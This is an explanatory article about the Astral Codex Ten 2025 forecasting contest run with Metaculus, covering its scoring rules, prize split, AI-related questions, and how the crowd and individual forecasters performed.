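# The Astral Codex Ten 2025 Prediction Contest and Its Questions About AI

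## What was the contest, and how were forecasts scored?

The ACX 2025 Prediction Contest was a public forecasting competition about events in 2025. Entrants assigned probabilities to questions about US politics, AI, international relations, the economy and culture, and after the year ended the organisers ranked them by how well those probabilities matched what happened. People competed alongside forecasting bots, which are programs that submit forecasts without a person choosing each one. These bots are usually built on a language model with news search.

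"ACX" stands for Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, who earlier wrote Slate Star Codex. Alexander ran the contest with Metaculus, an online platform where people and programs submit probabilities for future events and receive scores when the outcomes are known. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started the platform. Metaculus combines users' probabilities into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In a prediction market, by contrast, participants buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast.

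### From one blogger's predictions to a hosted contest

Alexander made a list of predictions each January and graded it afterwards. By the time of Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*, the graded lists went back to 2014. Readers joined in with Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022* (2022), when graduate students Sam Marks and Eric Neyman set up a form where anyone could answer Alexander's questions, except the personal ones. Entrants could not look at prediction markets or spend more than five minutes researching a question, and blank answers defaulted to Alexander's. The prize was "eternal glory" and a free subscription.

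That first contest had 508 participants and 71 questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023), Alexander wrote that he had already sent the prize emails when a participant pointed out flaws in how he and his colleagues had graded several questions. One asked whether Nancy Pelosi would announce plans to retire. She had announced only that she would step down as Democratic leader, so the answer to the question as written was No. The corrections changed third, fourth and fifth place, and Alexander recognised everyone who had placed in the top five under either version, seven people in all. Scores therefore depend heavily on the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question counts as Yes or No.

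The 2023 edition was bigger and offered cash prizes. Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) lists fifty questions and at least four prizes of $500. Metaculus hosted the questions, but people competing for the prizes still had to fill in Alexander's Google Form, and Alexander still judged the outcomes. About 3,300 people entered the version with the five-minute limit. Neyman scored their forecasts with the Metaculus scoring function. In Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), Alexander reported that the combined Metaculus forecast placed at the 99.5th percentile of entrants, ahead of every market and expert group he had compared. By then Metaculus was already running the 2024 edition at his invitation.

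### The 2025 edition

The next contest opened on 10 January 2025 with 36 questions listed. Entrants had until 31 January to submit forecasts. Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) advertised a prize pool of $10,000, four times the previous year's $2,500.

What excited Alexander most, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2025), was the bots. Many new ones had appeared, some with track records from "slightly sketchy situations", and he wanted to see how they ranked against the blog's best human forecasters. He was also pleased with the questions. He and Metaculus had looked for ones rigorous enough to judge fairly and of broad enough interest that anybody could have a view, and he promised readers that they would not face yet another obscure AI benchmark. (Rigour is hard to get right. One reader objected that a question on whether Iran would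 "possess" a nuclear weapon should ask about a test instead, since a test would leave less to argue over.)

Alexander had also hoped to set up a fair comparison between Polymarket, a large real-money prediction market, and Metaculus, which he believed usually forecasts more accurately. The two sides never arranged it because of the US election and the federal authorities' pursuit of Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan.

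He also had to ask people to enter before they knew how they had placed in 2024, because there were "some complications" with those results and Metaculus had asked him to wait. He named winners in February, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 369* (2025), and said that recalculating some scores had caused the delay.

Some readers disliked the contest's move to Metaculus. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, several said they would skip the contest rather than open another account. One who tried to register got a "wrong captcha" error in two browsers; a reply apologised for an overnight bug that had blocked sign-ups and said it was fixed. Phone users who could not work out how to enter a forecast were told to drag the slider under each question, and that typing a number did not seem possible. The most detailed complaint was that Metaculus was slower than the old form, because each forecast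 meant waiting for the site, finding the way back to the list and waiting again. This reader admitted spending less time thinking to compensate, and gave a 95% chance that participation would fall. Participation rose instead, with Metaculus (2025) reporting over 3,000 forecasters by early February, double the year before.

### How a forecast becomes a score

Suppose the question is whether a city's new tram line will open before the end of the year, and an entrant says 70%.

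The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the entrant gave to the outcome that occurred. An entrant who gave the line a 0.7 probability of opening scores ln 0.7, or about -0.36, if it opens, and ln 0.3, or about -1.20, if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better, and an entrant can reach zero only by giving 100% to the outcome that occurs.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The same 70% forecast scores (0.7 - 1)² = 0.09 if the line opens and (0.7 - 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower Brier scores are better, and an entrant who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

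The peer score, which Metaculus uses to rank people, starts from the log score and compares it with the competition. Metaculus takes the entrant's log score, subtracts the average log score of everyone else on the question, and multiplies by 100. With two rivals in the tram question, one at 50% and one at 90%, the results look like this:

| Forecast | Log score, opens / does not | Peer score, opens / does not | Brier score, opens / does not |
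|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | -0.69 / -0.69 | -46 / +106 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| 70% | -0.36 / -1.20 | +4 / +29 | 0.09 / 0.49 |
| 90% | -0.11 / -2.30 | +42 / -135 | 0.01 / 0.81 |

The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. The entrant at 70% beats the average whether or not the line opens, and by more when it doesn't, because the bold rival then scores so badly. A crowd's median tends to have a positive peer score for the same reason. It is in the middle of the forecasts, while different individuals are badly wrong on different questions, which lowers the average.

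Entrants maximize their expected log score by forecasting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 × ln p + 0.3 × ln(1 - p) from a forecast of p, which is highest at p = 0.7. Forecasting 70% gives an average of -0.61, compared with -0.76 for 90% and -0.69 for 50%. The expected Brier score is also best at 70%, where it is 0.21, compared with 0.25 at either 90% or 50%. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property "proper". The peer score is also proper, because an entrant's own forecast doesn't affect the rivals' average. A score equal to the probability given to the right answer would not be proper, since the same entrant would average 0.70 by forecasting 100% and only 0.58 by forecasting 70%.

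The log score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens would score minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts could offset, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. The higher forecast scores 0.009 more if the event happens and 2.3 less if it doesn't. A single wrong forecast of 99.9% can lose almost 700 peer points. The Brier score penalizes wrong forecasts of 99% and 99.9% almost equally, at 0.98 and nearly 1.00.

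This is largely why Metaculus prefers logarithmic scoring. It has said it wants to forecast rare, consequential events, and for those the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance matters. A commenter on the 2025 contest added a mathematical reason. Suppose two independent events both happen. One forecaster gave each a 60% chance, and another gave one 95% and the other 40%. The second forecaster gave a higher probability to both happening (38% against 36%), and so gets a better total log score but a worse Brier score.

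Entrants still use Brier scores to compare results across contests, since a peer score depends on who else entered, but the comparison is less reliable the more the questions differ. *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, on the blog Entropic Thoughts, reports its author's Brier scores as 0.21 in this contest and 0.12 in a Vox contest about the same year, and attributes the gap to Vox's easier questions.

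### Dividing the money

A proper score encourages people to report their true beliefs only if they care about the score itself, and prizes can give them a different goal. Nuño Sempere and a co-author have noted that when a tournament pays only its top few forecasters, trying to finish among them is different from trying to be accurate. Two entrants in the 2022 contest openly misstated their probabilities. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, gave some outcomes higher probabilities than he believed because he expected few others to back them and thought "last place was no worse than second". Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, used his pseudonym to announce that he was being overconfident on purpose.

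The 2024 prizes encouraged this. Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) offered $1,000, $625, $375, $300 and $200 for the first five places and nothing for anyone else, and notes that the site's other tournaments divide their prize money differently.

Metaculus announced the size of the 2025 prize pool but did not list individual prizes, so its general tournament rule probably applied. Under that rule, Metaculus adds up each entrant's peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero, and squares the total. Each entrant's share of the pool is proportional to that square, except that a negative total earns nothing. If three people finished with totals of 300, 150 and -50, the first would receive 80% of the money and the second 20%.

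The known payouts fit a rule of this kind and rule out a 2024-style split, which would have given first place $4,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026), the top five and the two best bots each received approximately $100, or about 1% of the pool. That is a more even split than Metaculus intended. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, applied the rule to past tournaments and found that the best forecaster would have taken 21% on average and the top ten 73%; the designers did not want a hundred people getting 1% each. The split was probably more even because there were thousands of entrants and only a few dozen questions, so many people finished with positive totals and the best of them finished close together.

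One commenter had predicted this in January, guessing that the top twenty would win $100 and those near hundredth place around $30. Another general rule would have ruled out the smaller prizes. For tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, it abolished prizes under $50 and gave the money to higher scorers, so a $10,000 pool could pay at most 200 people.

With so little extra money for coming first, entrants had much less reason to gamble than in 2024, but they still had some. Squaring favours uneven results, so an even chance of finishing on 100 or 300 points is worth more, on average, than a certain 200. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" only when a tournament has enough independent questions for luck to even out. An entrant who wanted the glory of first place more than the $100 was also in the same position as Kupyn in 2022.

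### One scoring moment

The ACX contest used spot scoring, which counts only the forecast standing at one fixed moment, in this case the end of January 2025. On most Metaculus questions, a forecaster's score is instead an average over the whole life of the question, so people who stop updating fall behind. A reader who had found earlier forecasting tournaments exhausting asked whether this one would also mean eleven months of work, and another replied that it would not, because only the forecasts standing on 31 January counted. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) sets out the same rule for the following year, with later updates affecting only the site's own leaderboards.

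Scoring only the forecasts in place at the end of January was sensible for a contest aimed at blog readers with jobs, but it narrowed what the scores measured. Someone who gave an event 30% in January, followed the news and moved to 95% by June was scored on the 30%. The rankings therefore reflected judgement up to eleven months ahead, and very little of the skill of reading new evidence. People who settled their forecasts at the end of January also had a slight advantage over those who answered on the first day and never returned, because they had seen the first eleven days of the new Trump administration. The fixed date did help the comparison Alexander cared about most, between bots and people. A bot can easily revise every forecast daily for a year, which few people would do, but revisions made after January did not affect its score.

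## Which questions concerned AI, and how did they turn out?

At least two of the contest's 36 questions concerned AI, one about guests on a podcast and the other about ordering coffee. There may well have been more, because Metaculus advertised AI as one of the contest's main subjects. Of the two, only the podcast question affected scores, because Metaculus annulled the coffee question just before the scoring date.

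### The Joe Rogan question

Metaculus' *Will any rationalist, effective altruist, or AI safety researcher...* (2025) asked whether anyone from those groups would "go on the Joe Rogan Experience before 2026". The show is one of the world's most popular podcasts, and its host, the comedian Joe Rogan, often talks to a guest for hours. Rationalists here are people who met through the forum LessWrong and related blogs, including Alexander's, to discuss how to reason better. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Both communities have worried about dangerous AI for many years, and many AI safety researchers come from them. The question was only partly about AI, because an effective altruist who talked only about malaria nets might also have counted.

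The question opened on 10 January 2025, and 1,306 people forecast on it. The community prediction was 55%, with the middle half of forecasts between 38% and 71%, and the question resolved Yes. The 55% almost certainly dates from before the deciding episode, because forecasts made after a clear Yes would have been close to 100% and raised it.

It isn't clear which episode decided the question. In April Rogan interviewed Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers whose company, Gladstone AI, works on the security risks of advanced AI. In July he interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has published on AI safety for more than a decade and is an AI safety researcher by almost any definition. The Harris brothers are a less clear case, since they are better known for advising governments than for research. A loose enough definition might also have included Elon Musk, a regular guest who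 has warned about AI for years.

The community earned a peer score of 4.5 on the question, which means it did slightly better than the average entrant. If it stood at 55% on the scoring date, the average log score was about -0.64, the same as for a forecast of 53%. Other forecasts would then have scored roughly as follows:

| Forecast | Log score, Yes / No | Brier score, Yes / No | Peer score after the Yes |
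|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | -1.61 / -0.22 | 0.64 / 0.04 | -97 |
| 38% | -0.97 / -0.48 | 0.38 / 0.14 | -32 |
| 55% | -0.60 / -0.80 | 0.20 / 0.30 | +4.5 |
| 71% | -0.34 / -1.24 | 0.08 / 0.50 | +30 |

An entrant who forecast 20% scored about 101 points less than one who forecast 55%. If no suitable guest had appeared, the 20% forecast would have scored about 58 points more. On average, 20% scores better than 55% only when the true chance is below about 36%, and a single Yes is weak evidence about whether the true chance was above or below that.

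Entropic Thoughts lists this question among four on which its author did much worse than the crowd. His Brier score was more than 0.15 higher than the community's, so if the community forecast 55%, he forecast about 40% or less. He thinks he underestimated how many people Rogan talks to, and may also have forgotten that "AI safety researcher" was becoming a more common job title.

The number of guests matters a lot. If Rogan has 150 guests in a year, and each independently has a one in 200 chance of belonging to one of the three groups, the chance that at least one of them does is 53%. If each guest's chance is one in 100, the overall chance rises to 78%. Someone who thinks of a few likely guests and asks whether Rogan would invite them can easily underestimate the overall chance.

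### The Starbucks question

Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery...* (2025) asked whether this would be possible "using one of these major AI interfaces before 2026". Metaculus records 1,298 forecasters and a community prediction of 75%, with the middle half of forecasts between 60% and 90%. The question was annulled on 30 January, a day before entries closed, so it didn't affect anyone's score.

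Metaculus may have acted so early in the year because of Operator, an AI agent that OpenAI had released on 23 January. Operator could use websites on a person's behalf, including to order food. The criteria may not have settled whether this counted as ordering Starbucks through an AI interface, or whether Starbucks or a delivery company had to have built a feature for the purpose. If they didn't, the answer could have been Yes before the contest closed to entries. This explanation is a guess based on the timing.

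One Astral Codex Ten reader called the Starbucks question a favourite and was sorry to lose it. The reader concluded that the hardest part of forecasting is asking the right question, with all necessary exceptions written in.

Annulments probably also explain why later accounts give fewer than 36 questions. Alexander put the number at 33 in Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, and Entropic Thoughts counted 32 yes-or-no questions with a definite outcome.

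### Public attention instead of capability

As Alexander had promised, the podcast and coffee questions avoided obscure AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their models. But neither question directly measured what AI could do, and AI could have improved enormously during 2025 without changing either answer. Rogan chooses guests partly by what interests the public. Language models can easily take a coffee order, but whether people can order coffee through a chatbot depends heavily on whether companies decide to connect their services.

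The previous year's contest included a question about AI capability, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024). Codeforces is a website where programmers compete to solve algorithm problems in timed contests. The question had 489 forecasters and a final community prediction below 1%, and it resolved No.

A question like that tests a real skill, but it barely separates good forecasters from bad ones if nearly everybody agrees. When the answer is No, a forecast of 1% beats a forecast of 5% by only 4 points. On the Rogan question, entrants at the 25th and 75th percentiles finished about 63 points apart. An organiser who wants a meaningful ranking therefore has good reason to prefer questions on which people disagree. Alexander's 2025 list seems to have had plenty of them. One reader complained of being much less certain than the year before, and close to 50% on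 several questions.

In the January comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader described a private test of AI capability with seven science questions that a bright chemistry and physics undergraduate should be able to answer. On 18 January 2025, OpenAI's o1 model answered two correctly, did poorly on another two, and made errors or needed prompting on the remaining three. The reader gave a 75% chance that ChatGPT would get all seven right by the start of 2027, then raised this to 80% after OpenAI announced Stargate, its plan for a very large investment in data centres.

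That forecast is easy to understand, and it is about what AI can do. The contest couldn't have used it unchanged, because the forecast covered two years and the forecaster also wrote and marked the test. An organiser could fix both problems by publishing the seven questions, setting a one-year deadline and appointing someone else to mark the answers.

### What AI Digest asked instead

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to a general audience, ran a survey about the same year that did ask about technical progress. The *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* responded to an argument about whether "scaling", the practice of building larger models with more data and computing power, was becoming less effective. Its organisers wanted people to write down their expectations in advance for later comparison with what happened. They asked about benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue, among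 other things. People could skip any question, and their answers were private by default. The organisers also put the questions on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that 421 people took part, most of them recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Of the participants, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, although four-fifths of those had five years or less. Participants also tended to expect that machines would very soon be able to outperform people at every task. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came fourteenth. The group was much more specialised than a blog's general readership, so a difference between its results and the contest's could come from the people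 as easily as from the questions.

The survey's figure for leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from about $4.5 billion to about $30.5 billion, one of the survey's largest changes. One participant had predicted about $17 billion, or nearly fourfold growth. The starting figure may have been too low, because another estimate put revenue at the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion. If that estimate is right, revenue grew nearly fivefold rather than nearly sevenfold, and the participant's growth forecast was only somewhat too low.

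The same person had expected AI to become a more prominent public concern than it did. One person's errors are weak evidence about forecasters in general, but they illustrate that commercial growth and public attention can move at different speeds. A forecaster could be right about how fast the industry would grow but wrong about measures of public attention, such as who would appear on Rogan's podcast.

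Another question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st...*, asked whether OpenAI would rate any of its own systems "Medium or higher on Model Autonomy" before applying safeguards. Model autonomy is, roughly, how far a model can act on its own in ways that might make it hard to control. The question resolved Yes.

This is closer to a measure of capability than a podcast appearance is, but it still depends on OpenAI's decisions, because the company chose the tests, set the thresholds and decided what to publish. A related survey question, Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, had a similar problem. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracked under its safety framework, so the absence of a "High" rating was no longer good evidence about how persuasive its models were.

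The number of forecasters also gives some support to Alexander's worry about narrow questions. Only six people had forecast the autonomy question on Metaculus, compared with about 1,300 for each of the two contest questions. The contest's prize money and Alexander's large readership explain much of that gap, but thousands of casual entrants still seem unlikely to want to study OpenAI's risk categories before answering.

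### The AGI question belonged to another contest

Metaculus also ran a 2025 contest with Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. The two contests shared some questions, so it is easy to attribute a question to the wrong contest. RyanBeck (2024) wrote *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* for the Vox contest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

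That question opened on 20 December 2024, and its scoring date was Christmas Day, more than a month before the ACX contest's. By late November 2025 it had 371 forecasters and a community prediction of 1%. Metaculus also put a copy in its autumn tournament for forecasting bots, and that copy resolved No.

We can infer little from the 1% about what people believed in January. Suppose a forecaster began the year thinking there was a 10% chance of such a claim, spread evenly over the twelve months. With one month left and no claim so far, they should say slightly less than 1%, even if they had learned nothing new about AI. The reader who missed the Starbucks question made a similar complaint about the 2025 contest, that the crowd's forecast on many questions seemed just to slide towards zero as time ran out. The contest's fixed scoring date helps here because everybody's forecast covers the same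 eleven months.

The AGI question also required forecasters to predict what companies would say. A lab could announce AGI to attract investors when its system fell well short, or build something that many people would call AGI and avoid the word. The No outcome therefore doesn't show how close any lab came to AGI.

### Readers' questions for 2026

For the next contest, Alexander asked readers to suggest the questions. He wanted questions with objective answers that would be known by the end of the year, such as whether Congress's approval rating would be above 40% on a particular date, rather than "Will Congress do a good job?" All the questions in the 2026 contest came from readers, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the ten best suggestions earned prizes of $150 to $700.

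At least two of the new questions were about AI. One was whether the United States would "enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order in 2026". Like the 2025 questions, it was about how people respond to AI. It also requires a judgement about what a law is for, since an order might mention safety in one paragraph and otherwise be about building data centres. Some readers objected that so many of the contest's questions were about America. In reply, one reader wondered how a US law would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

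The other question was whether a song created by AI would reach the top 20 before 2027. One reader asked what "created" meant. Would it count if people composed a song and an AI sang it? What if an AI drafted the lyrics, but people edited them, wrote the music and performed the song? What if a musician generated thousands of instrument loops with AI and used a couple of them in the backing track? The reader's forecast ranged from 80% to 5%, depending on the answers.

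That range is wider than most disagreements about the music business could justify. If the question resolves Yes, a forecast of 80% will score 277 points more than a forecast of 5%. If it resolves No, the 5% forecast will score 156 points more. Two people who agree completely about which songs will be hits and how musicians will make them could still have scores that far apart because they had different definitions in mind.

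A Metaculus question outside the contest asked whether an AI-created song would appear anywhere on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, before 2027. At one point in 2026, its 34 forecasters put the chance at 61.6%. That forecast is a poor guide to a question about the top 20, even if both questions define an AI song the same way, because the Hot 100 has a hundred places.

Another reader answered the question about definitions by explaining that anyone could find the resolution criteria on Metaculus by clicking on a contest question and scrolling down.

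## How accurate was the crowd, and who beat it?

The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.17 over the 32 questions that Entropic Thoughts counted, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Very few entrants probably did better, though nobody seems to have published how many. According to Astral Codex Ten, Peter Wildeford placed first out of 2,975.

Wildeford helps lead two organisations linked to effective altruism, Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He also writes a blog called The Power Law and has appeared on the Daily Show. mAd-topo, Haiku, PlankFlank and Andrew Clough took the next four places. Alexander didn't know any of them, and offered to profile them if they got in touch.

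In January 2025 Alexander told readers he would return with the results in 2026. He published them as a short item in a weekly open thread, and a longer analysis doesn't seem to have followed. The item gives places and prizes but no scores, so it doesn't show how far ahead Wildeford finished, which questions made the difference, or where the crowd would have placed. Alexander wrote that he often relies on Wildeford's blog for geopolitical opinions, and that the results suggest readers should too. Without scores by subject, though, readers can't tell whether Wildeford won because of his forecasts on geopolitics or on the American economy.

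In the 2023 contest, the combined Metaculus forecast placed at the 99.5th percentile. If the same share of entrants beat the crowd in 2025, about 15 people did. This estimate is rough, because Alexander described the 2023 forecast as giving more weight to people with better records, which the community prediction does not do.

### One experienced forecaster's results

Entropic Thoughts, a blog by one entrant, gives the fullest account of the 2025 results. The entrant had a Brier score of 0.21 and placed 218th out of 4,557. Alexander counted only 2,975 participants, and neither man explains the difference. The entrant's place was in the top 5% by his own count and would be in the top 7% by Alexander's. Even so, he was closer to the truth than the crowd on only 13 of the 32 questions.

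He probably ranked high partly because he answered every question. The questions with known participation each had about 900 to 1,300 forecasters, so more than half of the entrants skipped each one, even by Alexander's smaller count of entrants. Skipped questions probably counted as zero, so someone slightly better than average who answered everything could outrank a better forecaster who answered only five.

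His earlier results also show that a Brier score means little outside its contest. He placed 17th of 378 in one quarterly tournament with a score of 0.23, and 31st of 842 in another with 0.17.

Besides the question about Joe Rogan's guests, he did worse than the crowd by more than 0.15 Brier points on three questions, and better by more than 0.15 on another three. Those six turned out as follows:

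| Question | Outcome | Crowd's forecast of Yes | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine poverty lower than in late 2023 | Yes | 73% (September) | Crowd |
| US government releases more Epstein documents | Yes | 75% | Crowd |
| Musk stops advising Trump, and Trump criticises him | Yes | – | Crowd |
| One of five technology firms accepts cryptocurrency | No | 60–65% (inferred) | Author |
| US inflation lower than a year earlier | Yes (inferred) | 30% (September) | Author |
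| ICE deportations at least double | No | 39% or more (inferred) | Author |

The September figures are later than the forecasts that counted for the contest, so they are only a guide to what the crowd thought at the end of January.

### Where the crowd did better

Metaculus' *Will the poverty rate in Argentina be lower in the first half* (2025) compared the first half of 2025 with the second half of 2023. The World Bank (2025) gives the official rate as 42% in late 2023 and 53% in the first half of 2024, after President Javier Milei took office and devalued the peso. The 53% was the latest official figure when entrants made their forecasts, so a Yes seemed to need a fall of more than 11 points. Most of that fall had happened before the contest opened, but the government had not yet published it. Semafor's *Argentina poverty rate falls in boost to Milei* (2025) reported around the start of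 April that the rate had dropped to 38% in the second half of 2024.

The Entropic Thoughts author says he forecast the wrong thing. He asked whether people's living standards would change much in a year, which rarely happens, when he should have asked whether a poverty index could move quickly from one reading to the next. Inflation can push many people just above or below a poverty line without changing their lives much.

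The crowd gave a 75% chance to Metaculus' *Will the US government release additional Epstein documents in 2025?* (2025), about the files on the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It resolved Yes on 27 February, when the Justice Department released a first batch, much of which had already leaked. That was less than four weeks after the scoring date, so 75% is probably close to the forecast that was scored. Several agencies and other sources released more documents during the year, as Axios' *Here are all the "Epstein files" that have been released* (2025) describes. The Entropic Thoughts author cannot explain why he was so confident that there would be no release.

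Metaculus' question *Will Elon Musk cease to be an advisor to Donald Trump* required Musk to stop advising Trump and Trump to criticise him publicly. Both had happened by early June, when they fell out over Trump's spending bill. Musk thought the bill undermined his work on cutting the deficit, and Trump said Musk had gone "crazy", according to Fortune (2025). Within days Musk was deleting posts and endorsing Trump's actions again, but the question didn't require the quarrel to last. The Entropic Thoughts author knew that Trump was volatile but had assumed he would want to stay close to Musk's money.

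All four of the author's bad misses were on questions that resolved Yes. Expecting things to stay as they are is usually sensible on Metaculus, where only about 30% of yes-or-no questions resolve Yes, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). This expectation hurt his score a lot in the first year of a new administration, but it helped him on questions about cryptocurrency and deportations.

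### Where the crowd did worse

The cryptocurrency question would resolve Yes if Google, Meta, Amazon, Tesla, X or any of their subsidiaries accepted cryptocurrency for a "core service or product" on the last day of 2025. The Entropic Thoughts author worked from a base rate. If 5% of large technology companies accepted cryptocurrency, the chance that at least one of five did would be 1 - 0.95⁵, or 23%. He wrote that the crowd's forecast made sense only if nearly one in five large technology companies accepted it, which implies a crowd forecast of roughly 60 to 65%.

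His calculation treats the five companies as if they were picked at random. They were more likely than random companies to accept cryptocurrency, since Musk controlled two of them and Tesla had briefly sold cars for Bitcoin in 2021. But a similar question had already resolved No. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will any FAANG or Musk company accept crypto* (2022) covered Musk's companies and five technology giants, and its final forecast was 1%. Traders on Manifold were also more sceptical than the contest crowd. Their version, *On December 31, 2025, will Google, Meta, Amazon, Tesla, or X accept*, stood at 25% at one point. One trader there doubted that all five companies would accept cryptocurrency, and another pointed out that one would be enough.

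The crowd's mistake on inflation is more forgivable. Metaculus' *Will the 12-month percentage change in the US Consumer Price Index* (2025) compared the rates for November 2025 and November 2024, and in September the crowd put the chance of a lower rate in 2025 at 30%. The official rate for November 2025 was 2.7%, according to the release quoted in Calculated Risk's *BLS* (2025), which to one decimal place was the same as a year earlier. The Entropic Thoughts author had expected inflation to keep drifting down towards its normal level, and he counts the question among his successes, which implies that it resolved Yes, presumably on the unrounded figures.

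Even that narrow Yes was a late surprise. According to CME Group, economists had expected 3.1%, which would have made the answer No. A government shutdown had also prevented officials from collecting October's prices, and Généreux (2025), in *United States*, called the November data "rather unusual". The result is therefore poor evidence that the crowd misjudged inflation or that the author's theory of gradual decline was right.

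On deportations, the crowd seems to have put too much weight on Trump's promises. Metaculus' *Will at least twice as many deportations by U.S. ICE occur* (2025) compared deportations by ICE, the U.S. immigration enforcement agency, in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The Entropic Thoughts author wrote that a bureaucracy doubles its output about once in 13 years, not once in three, which suggests that the crowd's forecast was about a third. But it must have been at least 39%, because the crowd lost by more than 0.15 Brier points, and even a perfect forecast of 0% would beat 33% by only 0.11.

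ICE deported 271,484 people in fiscal 2024, according to Fortune (2024). That was nearly double the previous year's 142,580, so large increases were possible. But the 2025 fiscal year began in October 2024, and Joe Biden was president for almost a third of it. If deportations continued at the 2024 rate until Trump took office, they would then have had to run at almost two and a half times that rate for the annual total to double. The total was 320,000, an increase of 18%, according to USAFacts' *Immigration enforcement*. The crowd's forecast had fallen to 5% by November, but by then the fiscal year had ended and it was too late to affect the contest.

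If the crowd gave probabilities of 63% on the cryptocurrency question, 30% on inflation and 39% on deportations when the scores were taken, these three questions account for about a fifth of its total Brier score.

### Why the Vox crowd scored 0.07

The crowd in the Vox contest had a Brier score of about 0.07, far better than 0.17. As Entropic Thoughts suggests, the questions were probably easier, since its author's own score was better there by almost as much.

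Even a forecaster who knows the true probability p of every event can expect a Brier score of p × (1 - p) on each question. This is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance and only 0.01 for one with a 1% chance. Forecasters can therefore get low scores without much skill in a contest with many near-certainties. The crowd averaged 0.17 on the ACX contest's 32 questions. If the contest had included another 50 about events that everybody correctly gave a 1% chance, the crowd's average would have fallen to 0.07, even though nobody had forecast any better.

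Some questions were in both contests. One was *Will Argentina's year-over-year inflation be below 30% for December 2025?* (skmmcj, 2024), to which the crowd gave a 60% probability in late 2025, so not every Vox question was easy. If the shared questions were as hard as the rest of the ACX list, the average score on the other Vox questions must have been below 0.07.

Comparing each crowd with always guessing 50% doesn't remove the problem. The ACX crowd beat that baseline by 0.08 and the Vox crowd by 0.18. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the margin at 0.13 for Metaculus' Pro Forecasters, people with strong track records whom the site pays to forecast. By that measure, Vox's volunteers would look better than the professionals. He gives 0.04 for prediction markets on American football, where the league tries to keep the teams evenly matched.

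### How much a ranking proves

Ranking people who answered the same questions avoids this problem, but luck still matters a lot. Suppose every event in a contest has a 70% chance of happening, and Ana always says 70% while Ben always says 60%. When an event happens, Ana's Brier score is better than Ben's by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it doesn't, hers is worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). On average, her score is better by 0.7 × 0.07 - 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.01 per question.

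That advantage is small compared with the variation from one question to the next, which has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The standard error of an average, which measures its uncertainty, is this figure divided by the square root of the number of questions. Ana and Ben would need roughly 340 questions, or (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)², for her lead to be two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. That would take more than ten years at 32 questions a year. With the log score, they would need about 350 questions. In any single contest, Ben would finish ahead of Ana 23% of the time.

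Larger errors take far fewer questions to detect. If Ben said 50%, 84 questions would be enough, and if he said 40%, 37 would. A contest of this size can therefore identify someone who is badly wrong on nearly every question, but it can't reliably rank good forecasters.

These figures are also based on the assumption that the questions are independent, which wasn't entirely true in 2025. The Epstein, Musk and deportation questions all depended partly on how the new Trump administration would behave, so someone who misjudged it could lose points on all three. Writing enough independent questions by hand is slow, which is one reason Bosse and colleagues built a system of AI agents that produced 1,499 of them.

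Alexander had used Astral Codex Ten's 2023 results to examine how much luck mattered. Of the 15 best entrants in 2022, five entered again, and they finished at the 88th percentile on average. He concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and owe the rest of their ranking to luck. The sample is small, but his later evidence is similar. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he notes that only two of the top ten humans in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament were also in the top ten partway through the summer one.

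Combining forecasts worked better than looking for talented individuals. In 2023, the median rank of the 56 entrants whom earlier tournaments had identified as "superforecasters" was at the 70th percentile. A simple average of everyone's forecasts placed at the 95th, and an average of the superforecasters' forecasts placed higher. These combined forecasts did well even though the average entrant did slightly worse than someone would have by answering 50% to every question.

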